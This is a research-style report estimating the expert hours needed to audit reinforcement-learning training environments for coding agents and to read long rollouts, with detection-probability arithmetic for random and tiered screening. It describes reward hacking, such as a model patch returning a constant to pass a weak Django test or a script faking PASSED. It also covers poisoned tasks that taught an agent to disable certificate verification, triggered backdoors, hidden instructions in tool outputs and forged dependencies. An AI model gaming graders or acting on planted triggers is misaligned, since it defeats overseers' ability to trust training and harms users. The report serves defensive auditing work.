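# The cost of expert review of reinforcement learning environments, and tiered screening to stretch an audit budget

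## What an audit of training environments checks, and why expert time limits it

Developers train large language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training updates the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each task is part of an environment, which also contains the sandbox, files and tools for the attempt, and one training set can contain thousands of environments. An audit checks for environments whose scores don't reflect whether the work is correct, and for environments that someone has altered to teach the model unwanted behaviour. Software can do some of the checking, but the hard cases go to expert review, in which a person qualified to judge the environment inspects it, and that takes time. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) puts one round of repairs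 to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 coding tasks, at 404 engineer-hours.

### The parts, and one coding task

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and found that the field's vocabulary is unsettled. In their account, a task pairs an instruction with a grader, also commonly called a verifier, which is the code or model judge that turns an attempt into a reward. An environment that imitates a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks. A coding environment more often has only one, because a snapshot of a code repository is easy to set up. It usually comes as a Docker container, which bundles the code with the system files and libraries it needs. Vetting a coding environment therefore mostly means vetting one task.

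One example task comes from Django, a Python framework for websites. Hunwicks, in *HttpResponse doesn't handle memoryview objects*, reported that a web response built from a memoryview (a Python object that points at bytes elsewhere in memory) contained `b'<memory at 0x7fcc47ab2648>'` instead of `b'My Content'`. The reference solution, which is the fix that comes with the task and that auditors treat as correct, is Django's *Fixed #30294 -- Allowed HttpResponse to accept memoryview content*. It changes one line of non-test code so that Django converts a memoryview the same way as ordinary bytes, and it adds one test that builds a response from `memoryview(b'memoryview')` and checks that the content equals `b'memoryview'`.

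The benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real GitHub issues, includes this as task django-11133. The ticket is the instruction, the repository just before the fix is the starting point, and the tests are the verifier. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a training set in the same format. Its fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the reference solution is applied. Its pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after, and check behaviour that should not change.

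Rajan asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, for patches that would pass the tests of 49 such tasks without solving the issue. One of its patches for django-11133 returns the constant `b'memoryview'`. It passes because the new test runs the right line of code but tries only one value. On Hunwicks's own example, such a patch would give "memoryview" instead of "My Content". Rajan settled cases like this with an execution check, running each suspect patch and the reference solution on further inputs and comparing the results. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a method for strengthening such tests, calls this weakness a semantic blind spot, where tests accept superficially correct behaviour.

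*Sandman* (2026) describes a sandbox service for training and how one attempt at a task proceeds. The trainer starts a sandbox from the task's container image, and the model runs commands and edits files over many turns. When the model stops, the trainer extracts the model's changes as a patch, applies the patch in a separate grading sandbox and runs the tests there to obtain a reward. The full record of the attempt, called a rollout, contains the model's reasoning, its actions and the outputs it received.

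Training compares several rollouts of the same task. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports 16 rollouts for each of 1,568 prompts at every training step, about 25,000 in all. Under group relative policy optimization, a common algorithm, each rollout gets an advantage, the weight with which the update reinforces or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts on the Django task pass and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 fail and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If one of the four passed by returning the constant, the update reinforces it as strongly as each of the three real fixes.

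### Defective and poisoned environments

The Django task is a defective environment because nobody intended its test to accept a constant. A verifier can also be defective because it rejects correct work. An OpenAI audit that Rajan cites found this in at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks. Loose tests are common too. In Rajan's experiment, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference solution. A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, raised the figure to 57.8%, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests.

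Both attackers searched for loopholes and could see part of the reference solution. Rajan also ran 873 test-passing attempts from the data behind an open coding model. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19.4% did so on a case that the issue describes. A review by language models classed 6.9% as wrong fixes, though no person labelled those cases. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that 36.4% of the patches it classed as certainly incorrect were wrong because of faulty extra changes alongside the fix, so it may help reviewers to check for such changes.

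An environment can be poisoned without having a loophole. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) built poisoned tasks for coding agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools. The tasks ask for a function that fetches a web page over HTTPS. Every test server presents an untrusted certificate, so only a function that skips certificate verification can pass. In one system, Hyperagents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent then wrote itself instructions that frequently led it to disable verification on neutral tasks. The model's weights stayed fixed, and several other vulnerabilities that Roesner and Kohno tried did not take hold, so it is unclear how readily reinforcement learning would instil the same habit.

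The execution check runs a suspect patch beside the reference solution, so it works only if the reference is right. In this case, any reference solution that passes the certificate tests must itself skip verification, so the comparison would not reveal the problem.

Other attacks depend on a trigger, a rare pattern in the input that switches on the unwanted behaviour. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied several ways to plant one, including hidden instructions in the web pages and tool outputs that an agent reads while it collects training examples. A small number of poisoned examples made the trained agent leak confidential user data with over 80% success without hurting its performance on ordinary tasks, so a quality check based on task success would have missed the attack. Those models learned by imitating examples, but Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026),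 in *Backdoors in RLVR*, produced a triggered behaviour through reinforcement learning, with about 200 poisoned tasks, roughly 2% of the training set. Tampered program code can be just as hard to detect. According to *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026), it must compile and keep the program's observable behaviour, so that neither parsers nor test suites catch it, and its trigger must be rare in natural code.

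Most published cost figures nevertheless come from audits for defects. Developers have an immediate reason to pay for these audits, because Barber and Denain's interviewees named robustness against reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. Reward hacking is when a model earns reward without doing the task. Auditors can also confirm many of the defects they find by running code. They have no equally good test for tampering, because finding nothing may mean either that the environment is clean or that the change is well hidden.

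The search for tampering also covers more material. An expert can judge whether the Django task is sound by reading a ticket, a one-line fix and a short test, but checking for tampering requires finding out how the container was built. Ecosyste.ms' *SWE-bench instance*, a catalogue entry for a repackaged copy of the task, lists 18 Python packages, none fixed to an exact version, and four JavaScript packages. They sit on a base image tagged "latest", and the contents behind that tag can change from month to month. Scripts that run during the build can change files that the task never mentions. The finished image is a stack of layers, each recording changes to the files beneath it, so a later layer can hide what an earlier one added.

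Software dependencies are a realistic route for attackers to tamper with training environments. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that agent software relies on dozens of Python packages, any of which can carry a malicious update. In 2026 attackers planted code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had confirmed that the attack affected it. The planted code harvested credentials, and Nolan doesn't report that any environment was altered. The case is therefore evidence that attackers can reach a supplier, but it is little help in estimating how often they would poison its products.

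### Reviewing the environment or reviewing the rollouts

An expert can inspect an environment before training or read the rollouts it produces. Inspection covers material that a rollout normally lacks, such as hidden tests, build scripts, the reference solution and code that no attempt ran. A rollout contains only what the model did and saw, so an expert who reads one may learn that an attempt earned full reward but not why.

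Rollouts show what a model does in an environment, which reviewers predict poorly. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) criticises checks done before training because they test an environment only with the initial model and miss flaws that surface after tens of updates. Rollouts can also help a reviewer find the faulty task. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports four confirmed cases of reward hacking, all from the same task, in an audit of 4,352 rollouts.

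The comparison is less clear-cut for poison. Someone reading rollouts from the certificate tasks would see the model repeatedly switch off a security check and collect the reward, which is probably easier to notice than the server settings that led to it. A trigger that occurs in only a few rollouts would be harder to find, because each training step yields 25,000 rollouts of 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each. Training may also have updated the model's weights on those rollouts before anyone reads them.

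### What a random sample can promise

Suppose that experts have time for n reviews in a set of N environments, of which k are poisoned, and that they choose the n uniformly at random. Any given poisoned environment has a chance n/N of landing in the sample. An expert who reviews it recognises the poison with probability h, the reviewer sensitivity. The audit therefore catches that environment with probability hn/N and misses it with probability 1 − hn/N. It fails altogether only if it misses all k. Treating the misses as independent gives the detection probability, the chance of finding at least one:

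detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − hn/N)^k

The formula is approximate because experts do not draw the same environment twice, which makes the misses slightly dependent on each other. At the sizes used here, the error is a few hundredths of a percentage point.

With N = 10,000, k = 20 and n = 600, the chance that a perfect reviewer (h = 1) catches at least one poisoned environment is 1 − 0.94^20, or about 71%. With h = 0.8, it falls to 1 − 0.952^20, or about 63%. The value 0.8 is an assumption and isn't based on any measurement of experts reviewing poisoned training environments. At h = 0.8, the audit would need about 1,740 reviews to reach 95%, nearly three times the 600 budgeted.

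The chance of catching a poisoned environment depends heavily on how many there are. With a perfect reviewer, the same 600 reviews have a 6% chance of catching one if k = 1, and are almost certain to catch at least one if k = 200. If an attacker needs only a fixed number of poisoned environments, however large the training set, then larger sets favor the attacker because the number of reviews required grows in proportion to N.

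The independence assumption is also optimistic. Suppose h = 0.8 means that reviewers always recognise four out of five tampering techniques and never recognise the fifth. If the attacker picks one of the five at random and uses it throughout, the detection probability is 0.8 × 71%, or about 57%. Reviewers also have to distinguish poisoned environments from those with ordinary mistakes. If a fifth of all environments had loose tests, 600 reviews would cover about 120 of those and, on average, 1.2 poisoned environments.

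A cascade is meant to make better use of the same expert hours. A cheap screen, automated or model-based, checks every environment and sends a share F, the flag rate, to the experts. The screen flags a poisoned environment with probability s, the screen sensitivity, and the expert who receives it recognises the poison with probability h. At F = 6% the experts still do 600 reviews, now on the environments that look most suspicious. If the screen clears a poisoned environment, no expert sees it unless experts also review a random sample of cleared environments. An attacker can try to make an environment look ordinary to the screen, but this doesn't change its chance of being picked in a random draw. The open questions are how many expert hours a cascade saves and how much of the random sample's guarantee still holds when s is unknown.

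## Estimating the expert hours to vet one environment

Published audits usually report total hours or an average per task, so budgeting for each step of a review requires some judgement. This section estimates the time a reviewer spends on each step, then compares the sum with measured totals from similar work.

### The steps of a review

A review starts with the instruction, the tests and the reference solution. The expert checks whether the instruction states everything the tests require, and whether the tests cover everything the instruction asks for. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which describes a repair of SWE-Bench Pro, includes a task that fails this check. The instruction told the model to fall back on a directory name, so two model set-ups reported `Sample.app`. The hidden test expected `Sample`, because the reference solution strips the suffix, a step the instruction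 never mentioned. To notice this before any model fails, a reviewer has to compare the reference solution with the instruction in detail.

Reading time depends on the size of the change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found an average of about 17 changed lines in the reference solutions it sampled from SWE-bench Verified. Reference solutions in SWE-Bench Pro often span several files. The closest measurement of reading time comes from *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a coding benchmark whose three annotators averaged one task per hour. They compared the issue, the reference solution, a model's patch and the execution logs to decide whether an automated judge had scored the attempt correctly. They had more material to read than a first reading of an environment involves, but their job as described didn't include searching for loopholes.

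The reviewer then builds the container and runs the verifier on the reference solution and on one that changes nothing. The first should pass and the second should fail, as happened on all 642 tasks that Dan and colleagues released. Software can do this unattended, so it takes a few minutes of an expert's time unless something goes wrong and the expert has to debug an unfamiliar build. Dan and colleagues found verifiers that ran out of memory because they tested a whole repository, a test tool that started up to 128 workers on small files and crashed, and a task whose test never ran because the image lacked a software package.

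Next, the reviewer tries to earn the reward without doing the work. Some shortcuts, like the constant in the Django example, exploit a weak test, and others exploit the grading system. Under the original SWE-Bench Pro verifier, a scripted agent could get full marks by replacing the `python3` program with a script that prints `PASSED`. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, notes that if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the verifier checks only the waypoints, a driving route also passes.

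Checking a grader against reward hacking has no natural end, and one founder told Barber and Denain that it takes many iterations. A model can make most of the attempts to exploit the grader, but an expert may still have to judge whether a passing solution is a shortcut or an unusual correct answer.

The reviewer also inspects the code around the task, including the build files, the scripts that run the tests, the parser that turns test output into a score, and the installed packages. Many defects are in these files. Of the 391 tasks that Dan and colleagues repaired and kept, they classed 228 under verifier or environment defects, and 223 of those needed task-specific changes only to grading files. Finally, the reviewer records a verdict with evidence. In the SWE-Bench Pro repair, engineers noted whether each claimed defect held, held in part or did not hold, and cited the file and line.

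The table estimates the minutes one expert would spend reviewing one coding environment. The low column is for a task as small as the Django one, with working automation. The middle column is for an ordinary fix in a large repository, and the high column is for a change across several files with a build that needs debugging. All the minutes are assumptions, and only the reading step has a closely related measurement.

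| Step | Low | Middle | High | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the instruction, tests and reference solution | 10 | 35 | 90 | *SWE-Cycle*: about 60, including a model's patch and logs |
| Build the container | 2 | 5 | 20 | None |
| Run the reference and empty solutions | 2 | 5 | 20 | None |
| Try to pass without solving the task | 5 | 35 | 120 | None |
| Inspect scripts and dependencies | 5 | 25 | 60 | None |
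| Record the verdict and evidence | 6 | 15 | 50 | None |
| Total | 30 | 120 | 360 | Whole reviews only |

The budget leaves out a time-consuming check in which another person solves the task without seeing the reference solution. This is the most direct way to find out whether the instruction is sufficient. In *OSWorld 2.0*, two annotators independently completed each task from start to finish. A skilled user needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task, so two solves of a typical task take about 3.2 hours, which is more than the middle budget for all the other steps combined.

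### What the 404 hours cover

The best measured total for coding environments comes from Dan and colleagues. They contracted 23 engineers, each working in a programming language they write professionally, who spent 404 hours on the SWE-Bench Pro repair. The hours per task depend on which tasks one counts:

| Tasks counted | Number | Hours per task |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in the last round of audits | 200 | 2.0 |
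| Repaired or retired over the whole project | 480 | 0.84 |
| All tasks in the original set | 731 | 0.55 |

The best estimate of the time one review takes is 2.0 hours. The methods section ties the 404 hours to the flagged tasks, although the abstract mentions them alongside the 480 tasks that were repaired or retired. Two model-based audits had flagged 200 tasks, and the engineers ruled on every flag. The other 531 tasks had no flags, so the 0.55-hour figure is an average over 731 tasks, most of which did not get this review. That average may help someone budgeting a similar cascade, but it understates the time needed to examine one environment.

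The 480 tasks include 157 of the flagged tasks and 323 others that Dan and colleagues changed in a final review of the whole set, mostly by editing grading files. The paper doesn't assign any of the 404 hours to that final review, or give separate hours for an earlier round in which engineers revised 387 tasks. The full repair therefore probably took more than 404 hours of human work.

It is also unclear whether the 404 hours include the blind re-implementations. For each of these, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the edited instruction, and the edit shipped only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The abstract mentions this work in the same sentence as the 404 hours, but the methods section gives the hours only for adjudicating flags.

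The difference could be large, because the engineers' review led to edits on 69 tasks. If each edit led to a two-hour re-implementation, that work would account for 138 of the 404 hours and leave about 1.3 hours per flagged task. At four hours each, it would leave about 0.6. If the 404 hours exclude the re-implementations, the estimate of 2.0 hours per flagged task stands, and the re-implementation time is extra.

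The engineers also started from flags that each named a suspected defect, and flags from one of the two audits came with a proposed edit. An expert reviewing an environment without flags would also need time to find the defects. But the 404 hours include second reviews of high-priority flags and probably some time spent writing corrections, which an audit that only accepts or rejects environments would not need. These differences may partly cancel out, but the paper does not break down the hours in enough detail to show by how much.

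### Hours from other benchmarks

Reviews of comparable tasks mostly took between one and two hours per person. In *ORCA* (2026), a benchmark for translating data-science code, a task with several files took about an hour to check and an hour and a half to write. Small tasks took about 15 minutes to check and 20 to write. *OS-Omni* (2026), a set of 300 tasks on computers and phones, needed 400 person-hours of double-checking, or about 1.3 hours per task.

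*AgentHorizon* (2026) tested model-based judges using 850 recordings of people carrying out desktop tasks. The contractor reported that each recording took 1.7 hours for a first review, 0.25 hours for sorting mistakes into categories, and 1.2 hours for a second review. That totals 3.15 hours, compared with 4 hours to create and record the task. Reviewing a recording is only roughly similar to vetting an environment, but the overrun is useful to know about. The whole job was originally estimated at 1,960 hours but took about 6,080, because calibrating the reviewers' standards led to extra review passes.

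Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used set of command-line tasks, would be a closer comparison. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) mentions "substantial manual and LM-assisted verification" of each task but gives no hours. Secondary accounts report more than three person-hours per task, but the estimates below do not rely on that number because the announcement doesn't confirm it.

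The measured review times therefore support a middle estimate of about two hours per environment. The estimate would be lower if auditors did not need to look for loopholes, a task the *ORCA* and *OS-Omni* figures may not include.

### What several reviewers add to the bill

Large audits often assign several experts to each task. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 hard problems in the later audit, and another team checked any issue an expert raised. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged.

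OpenAI doesn't give hours for these campaigns, but the number of reviews allows a rough estimate. If each review took an hour, the rate in *SWE-Cycle*, the first campaign would have taken about 5,100 hours, the second at least 830 and the SWE-Bench Pro audit 1,430. If each review took two hours, five reviewers would spend ten hours in total on each environment.

This much review is needed because individual experts disagree. METR asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review 47 human-written fixes that those projects had already merged. The maintainers, who didn't know where the fixes came from, accepted only 68%. On average they rated the same fixes as about 90% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was about finishing touches. Whether a verifier is sound is a narrower question, so reviewers may agree on it more often.

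Using experienced reviewers can reduce the number of reviews needed. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which selects tasks from many benchmarks, required at least one review from a senior reviewer or two from junior reviewers. A panel of three senior reviewers then discussed the remaining tasks.

Extra reviewers help less if they all overlook the same things. Three experts had reviewed each of the 138 hard problems in 2024, yet OpenAI later found material flaws in 82 of them. OpenAI picked these problems because a model often failed them, so the share of flawed problems in the full benchmark is probably lower. Even so, the 82 make up 16% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. If each reviewer had independently caught 80% of such flaws, fewer than 1% of the flawed problems would have passed the review.

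For a random audit, repeated review can even lower the chance of finding poison. Take the earlier example of 10,000 environments, 20 of them poisoned, with time for 600 reviews and a reviewer sensitivity of 0.8. One review each for 600 environments gives a detection probability of about 63%. If three experts review each of 200 environments and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them recognises the poison rises to 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. But the audit covers only a third as many environments:

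detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.992 × 200/10,000)^20 ≈ 33%

A second review is more worthwhile when there is already some doubt about an environment. Dan and colleagues reserved a second independent review for high-priority flags. If a fifth of environments need a second review of the same length, total review hours rise by 20%, whereas reviewing every environment twice would double them.

### A check against market prices

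The price of a training task sets a rough upper limit on how much checking its supplier can afford. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. In rare cases, a complex software engineering task costs as much as $20,000.

Converting this to hours requires an hourly rate. *ORCA* paid its annotators, who had 5 to 10 years of experience in data science, $24 an hour. A contracted professional engineer probably costs more, so this estimate assumes $100 an hour, including overheads. At that rate, $200 pays for 2 hours of work and $2,000 pays for 20, covering both writing and checking the task.

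Checking took 14% of the combined hours in *OS-Omni*, 40% for the larger tasks in *ORCA* and 44% in *AgentHorizon*. At those shares, a $2,000 task would include roughly 3 to 9 hours of checking, and a $200 task 17 to 53 minutes. The price of an expensive task would therefore easily cover a two-hour review, but for the cheapest tasks, an independent two-hour review would cost as much as the task itself.

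These hour estimates are probably too high, because the price also includes the supplier's margin. Exclusivity raises prices too. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, so a $2,000 exclusive task may involve only as much labour as a $400 or $500 task that the supplier sells to several laboratories.

Replicas of websites and office software need a different calculation because many tasks share one environment. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts the price of a typical website replica at about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. If an expert spends 40 hours reviewing a replica that supports 200 tasks, that review adds 12 minutes per task, although each task still needs its own check. Kourabi and Patel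 report that laboratories also reuse these replicas for later models, which spreads the review time further as long as nobody has changed the replica since the review.

Prices are also a poor guide for tasks that software extracts from public code. In SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that Kourabi and Patel describe, a language model writes the installation instructions and a program checks that the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. The pipeline turned 450,000 proposed code changes into 21,336 tasks. Because building each task takes so little human work, expert review could easily become the largest labour cost.

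### Research environments

There appear to be no direct measurements of the time needed to vet a research environment, but related work gives some idea of the scale. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) tests models on replicating 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The verifier for each paper is a rubric, a weighted tree of criteria that a judge marks as pass or fail. Each rubric took several weeks to write, review and approve with an author of the original paper. That is elapsed time, so the number of working hours could be much smaller.

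Grading a single attempt took an expert tens of hours because the rubrics are so detailed. They contain 8,316 criteria, about 416 per paper. Starace and colleagues split each requirement until they estimated that an expert could judge each part in less than 15 minutes. At the full 15 minutes per criterion, an average paper would take 104 hours, so experts must have judged many criteria faster to finish in the reported tens of hours.

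Having a second person solve the task is hardly practical at this scale. Researchers with machine-learning PhDs worked on three of the papers, and their best attempts after 48 hours scored an average of 41.4%. The tasks in *FrontierPhysics* (2026) come from research projects that took contributors an average of about 270 days each. Its reviewers check that the prompt doesn't give away knowledge that a competent researcher should have. Contributors run at least three attempts with strong models, and the reviewer reads the rollouts for correct work that would fail and incorrect work that would pass.

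Not all of this work needs a senior expert. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of Earth-science tasks, used six reviewers with doctoral-level expertise and twenty undergraduates. The undergraduates checked sources and repeated calculations, while the senior reviewers set the scientific direction and approved the scoring. The 26 people averaged more than 50 hours each, for a total of more than 1,300, but that includes designing the tasks, so it can't be used to estimate the time needed to vet one.

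Research environments vary widely, so the estimate has to be a range. At the low end is a small machine-learning problem with one numerical score, such as improving a model's accuracy on a fixed test set. An expert might need 5 hours to vet it: 1 hour to understand the method, 1.5 hours to check the data and scoring script, half an hour to run a baseline, and 2 hours to look for shortcuts such as access to the test answers.

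For a paper replication like those in *PaperBench*, the expert could spend 3 hours on the paper, 7 on reading 416 criteria at a minute each, and 4 on the container and scripts. Grading one model's attempt on a sample of 24 criteria could take up to 6 more hours, for a total of up to 20. Grading the whole attempt instead would take about 50 hours and raise the total to about 64. These figures are assumptions, except for the number of criteria and the rough time to grade them.

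### Estimates per environment, and the extra cost of looking for poison

The estimates in the next table are hours for one expert and exclude a blind solve by a second person.

| Review | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding environment, for defects | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Coding environment, for poison as well | 1.5 | 6 | 17 |
| Research environment, for defects | 5 | 20 | 64 |

The estimates for poison have the weakest support, because all the measured hours come from ordinary quality checks. These estimates assume that most of the extra time goes into checking software packages. The catalogue entry for the Django container lists 22 packages. If an expert takes 10 minutes to compare each installed package with its published release, that adds about 3.7 hours to the middle estimate, for a total of about 6. At half an hour per package, it adds 11 hours to the high estimate. The low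 estimate assumes that software confirms nearly all the matches and leaves the expert an hour of extra work. At the middle estimates, an audit with 1,200 expert hours could vet 600 coding environments for defects, but only 200 for poison.

A perfect match shows only that the installed package is the published one, and the published release may contain malicious code, as happened with LiteLLM. Reading the source of all 22 packages would take far longer than the high estimate allows, so the expert has to decide which suppliers to trust.

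An expert looking for poison also often starts without a specific claim to test, whereas the engineers who worked on SWE-Bench Pro could confirm or reject a specific claim about a particular task.

Several of the usual checks are also less informative when an environment may be poisoned. A poisoned environment, like a sound one, can pass the reference solution and fail an empty solution. A blind solve would help against the certificate tasks from Roesner and Kohno's experiment, because an engineer who wrote ordinary, secure code would fail the tests and probably ask why. It would do little against a trigger, because an engineer could solve the task normally without noticing the pattern.

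Reading the reference solution for tampering also takes more care than checking that it works. Dan and colleagues looked for similar tricks in patches written by models, where the danger was a forged dependency. They searched for instructions that redirect a dependency to a local copy, checksum entries for modules missing from the image, and large new directories that imitate an outside library. Software can search for these patterns, but an attacker who knows the list can use a different trick.

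Sharing one check among tasks that use the same packages can bring the time per task back down. The 731 original tasks in SWE-Bench Pro come from 11 repositories, or about 66 tasks per repository. If all the tasks from one repository used identical packages, a 3.7-hour check would add only three or four minutes to each. The real saving would be smaller, because tasks start from different versions of the code and may need different packages. Auditors would also have to use software to confirm that the shared files are identical in every container, since an attacker may have changed them in only one.

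## Estimating the expert hours to read one long rollout

The closest measurements of how long it takes to read a rollout come from research on why AI agents fail, in which people read the full record of a run and mark where it went wrong. Readers in the studies below spent about 9 to 40 minutes on a first reading of a run, but most of the runs were much shorter than the longest rollouts in training. Extrapolating to a longer rollout gives 3.5 hours by one reasonable method and 25 hours by another.

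### Measured reading times

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports how long experts took to read runs of two lengths, which makes its measurement the best suited to extrapolation. Three experts, each with at least five years of AI experience, read 289 failed runs in which several agents took turns working on a task. They judged whether each step had contributed to the failure, and for each faulty step they wrote down the reason and what the agent should have done instead. Each expert took about 31 minutes per run for runs averaging 33 steps and 14 minutes per run for runs averaging 8 steps. The readings took 346 hours in total.

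For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked for a more detailed review. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging went through every model call and tool call in order, recording the type, evidence and severity of each error. They then rated the whole run for reliability, security, planning and how well the agent followed instructions. This first pass took an average of 30 minutes for runs on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools, and 40 minutes for bug fixes from SWE-bench. Machine-learning researchers then verified the labels in four rounds of 20 minutes each, bringing the total to about 110 minutes for a GAIA run and 120 for a SWE-bench run. Nobody checked facts outside the record, such as information on the web, which Deshpande and colleagues note would take longer.

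A third figure comes secondhand from *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), which reports that *Who&When*, an earlier benchmark, took 84.3 person-hours for 184 failed runs. Three experts labelled the runs independently, discussed uncertain cases and checked one another's work. *MAADBench* converts this to 27.5 minutes per run for each expert, but 84.3 hours divided by 184 runs is 27.5 minutes for all three together. If every expert read every run, each spent about 9 minutes per run. The reported cost of $9.20 per run at $20 an hour also fits a total of 27.5 minutes.

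*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the longest runs, averaging 156 steps. Its 22 annotators, all master's or doctoral students in computer science, had to name the agent role responsible for the failure and the earliest decisive error that the agents never repaired. This typically took 30 to 40 minutes, with model-written summaries to help the students navigate the record.

The table compares the first readings. It takes 35 minutes as the midpoint for Zhang and colleagues.

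| Study | Average steps | What the reader had to do | Minutes per reader | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In and colleagues, short runs | 8 | Judge every step | 14 | 105 |
| In and colleagues, longer runs | 33 | Judge every step | 31 | 56 |
| Deshpande and colleagues, GAIA | 8.3 | Classify every error | 30 | 217 |
| Deshpande and colleagues, SWE-bench | 32.6 | Classify every error | 40 | 74 |
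| *Who&When*, from Ma and colleagues | 22 | Find one agent and step | 9 | 25 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 156 | Find one role and step, with summaries | 35 | 13 |

The time per step depends heavily on what the reader is asked to do. Readers spent 13 to 25 seconds per step when they had to find a single error, and about a minute or more when they had to judge every step. The size of a step also varies between logs. One log may record a whole model call as a step and another a single message, so Zhang and colleagues caution against comparing average lengths between benchmarks.

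### Two extrapolations to longer rollouts

The first method draws a straight line through the two averages from In and colleagues:

minutes per step = (31 − 14) / (33 − 8) = 0.68

reading time in minutes ≈ 8.6 + 0.68 × number of steps

For a rollout of 300 steps, this gives about 213 minutes, or 3.5 hours. The same calculation with the two averages from Deshpande and colleagues gives 27 minutes plus 0.41 minutes per logged call, or 2.5 hours for 300 calls.

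Each line is drawn through only two points and extends to about nine times the longest average run length. In each study, the short and long runs also came from different kinds of agent system, so length may not explain the whole difference in time. The time per step could rise in longer rollouts because the reader has to connect events that are far apart. In half of Zhang and colleagues' runs, at least 48 steps followed the decisive error. The time per step could also fall if the agent repeats the same actions. At 156 steps, the line gives 1.9 hours, more than three times what Zhang and colleagues' students needed, but the students were looking for only one error and had summaries.

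The second method assumes the expert reads every word. At about 0.75 words per token, a 500,000-token rollout contains 375,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a normal speed for ordinary prose, reading it takes 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours. Code and logs probably take longer per word. For rollouts of 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, the lengths Xiaomi reports for its training, the same calculation gives 5.5 to 7.5 hours.

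If the 300 steps and the 500,000 tokens describe the same rollout, someone reading at 250 words a minute for 3.5 hours would get through about 53,000 words, or 14% of the text. In that case, the two estimates differ by a factor of seven because the first comes from people who skipped most of the text.

Annotators seem to skip even more of the SWE-bench runs in *TRAIL*. The raw file for one run averages about 617,000 tokens, which would take 31 hours to read in full at normal reading speed. In 40 minutes, an annotator could read only about 2% of it. The raw files overstate how much there is to read, because they include identifiers, settings and other bookkeeping. They probably also repeat a lot of text, since an agent usually sends the conversation so far with every new model call.

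### What a reader can skip

Agents spend much of a coding rollout exploring. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) classified the steps in runs by five models. In runs that solved the task, about half of the steps were useful exploration, such as searching the repository and reading files, 30% made a correct change to the code or the system, and 22% were ineffective. A reader who wants to know where a patch came from can skim most of the files and directory listings the agent printed.

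Readers can also skip many of the agent's mistakes. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked 381 errors in 50 failed runs, or about 7.6 per run. Only one error in each run was the critical one that led to the failure. The agent later repaired 62% of the others, and another 7% remained but had no effect.

These shortcuts are riskier when an expert is looking for poison. During exploration, the agent reads web pages and tool outputs, and Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions there in one of their attacks. A trigger could be a single phrase in a file that the agent opened and never mentioned again. A brief mistake that the agent corrected may also matter, such as sending private data to an outside server before returning to the task. The expert therefore has to read more of the tool output than the annotators in these studies probably did.

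### Aids that shorten reading

*LongRCA Bench* used a DeepSeek model to write the summaries and instructed it to describe what happened without judging what caused the failure. The students used the summaries to navigate the original record but had to support each answer with evidence from the record itself. The figure of 30 to 40 minutes includes this help, so we can't tell from it how much time the summaries saved.

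A summary of a poisoned rollout could leave out the one line that matters. The summarising model reads the same text as the agent, so hidden instructions might affect it too. An expert can reduce these risks by checking some passages that the summary presents as routine, though this uses up some of the time saved.

*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a workbench that converts six log formats into an ordered list of steps. The workbench shows which agent delegated each piece of work and keeps the original question and final answer on screen. A language model suggests a label for each step, and a reviewer confirms or changes it. The reviewer also chooses the questions to ask about each step, although the model can propose some.

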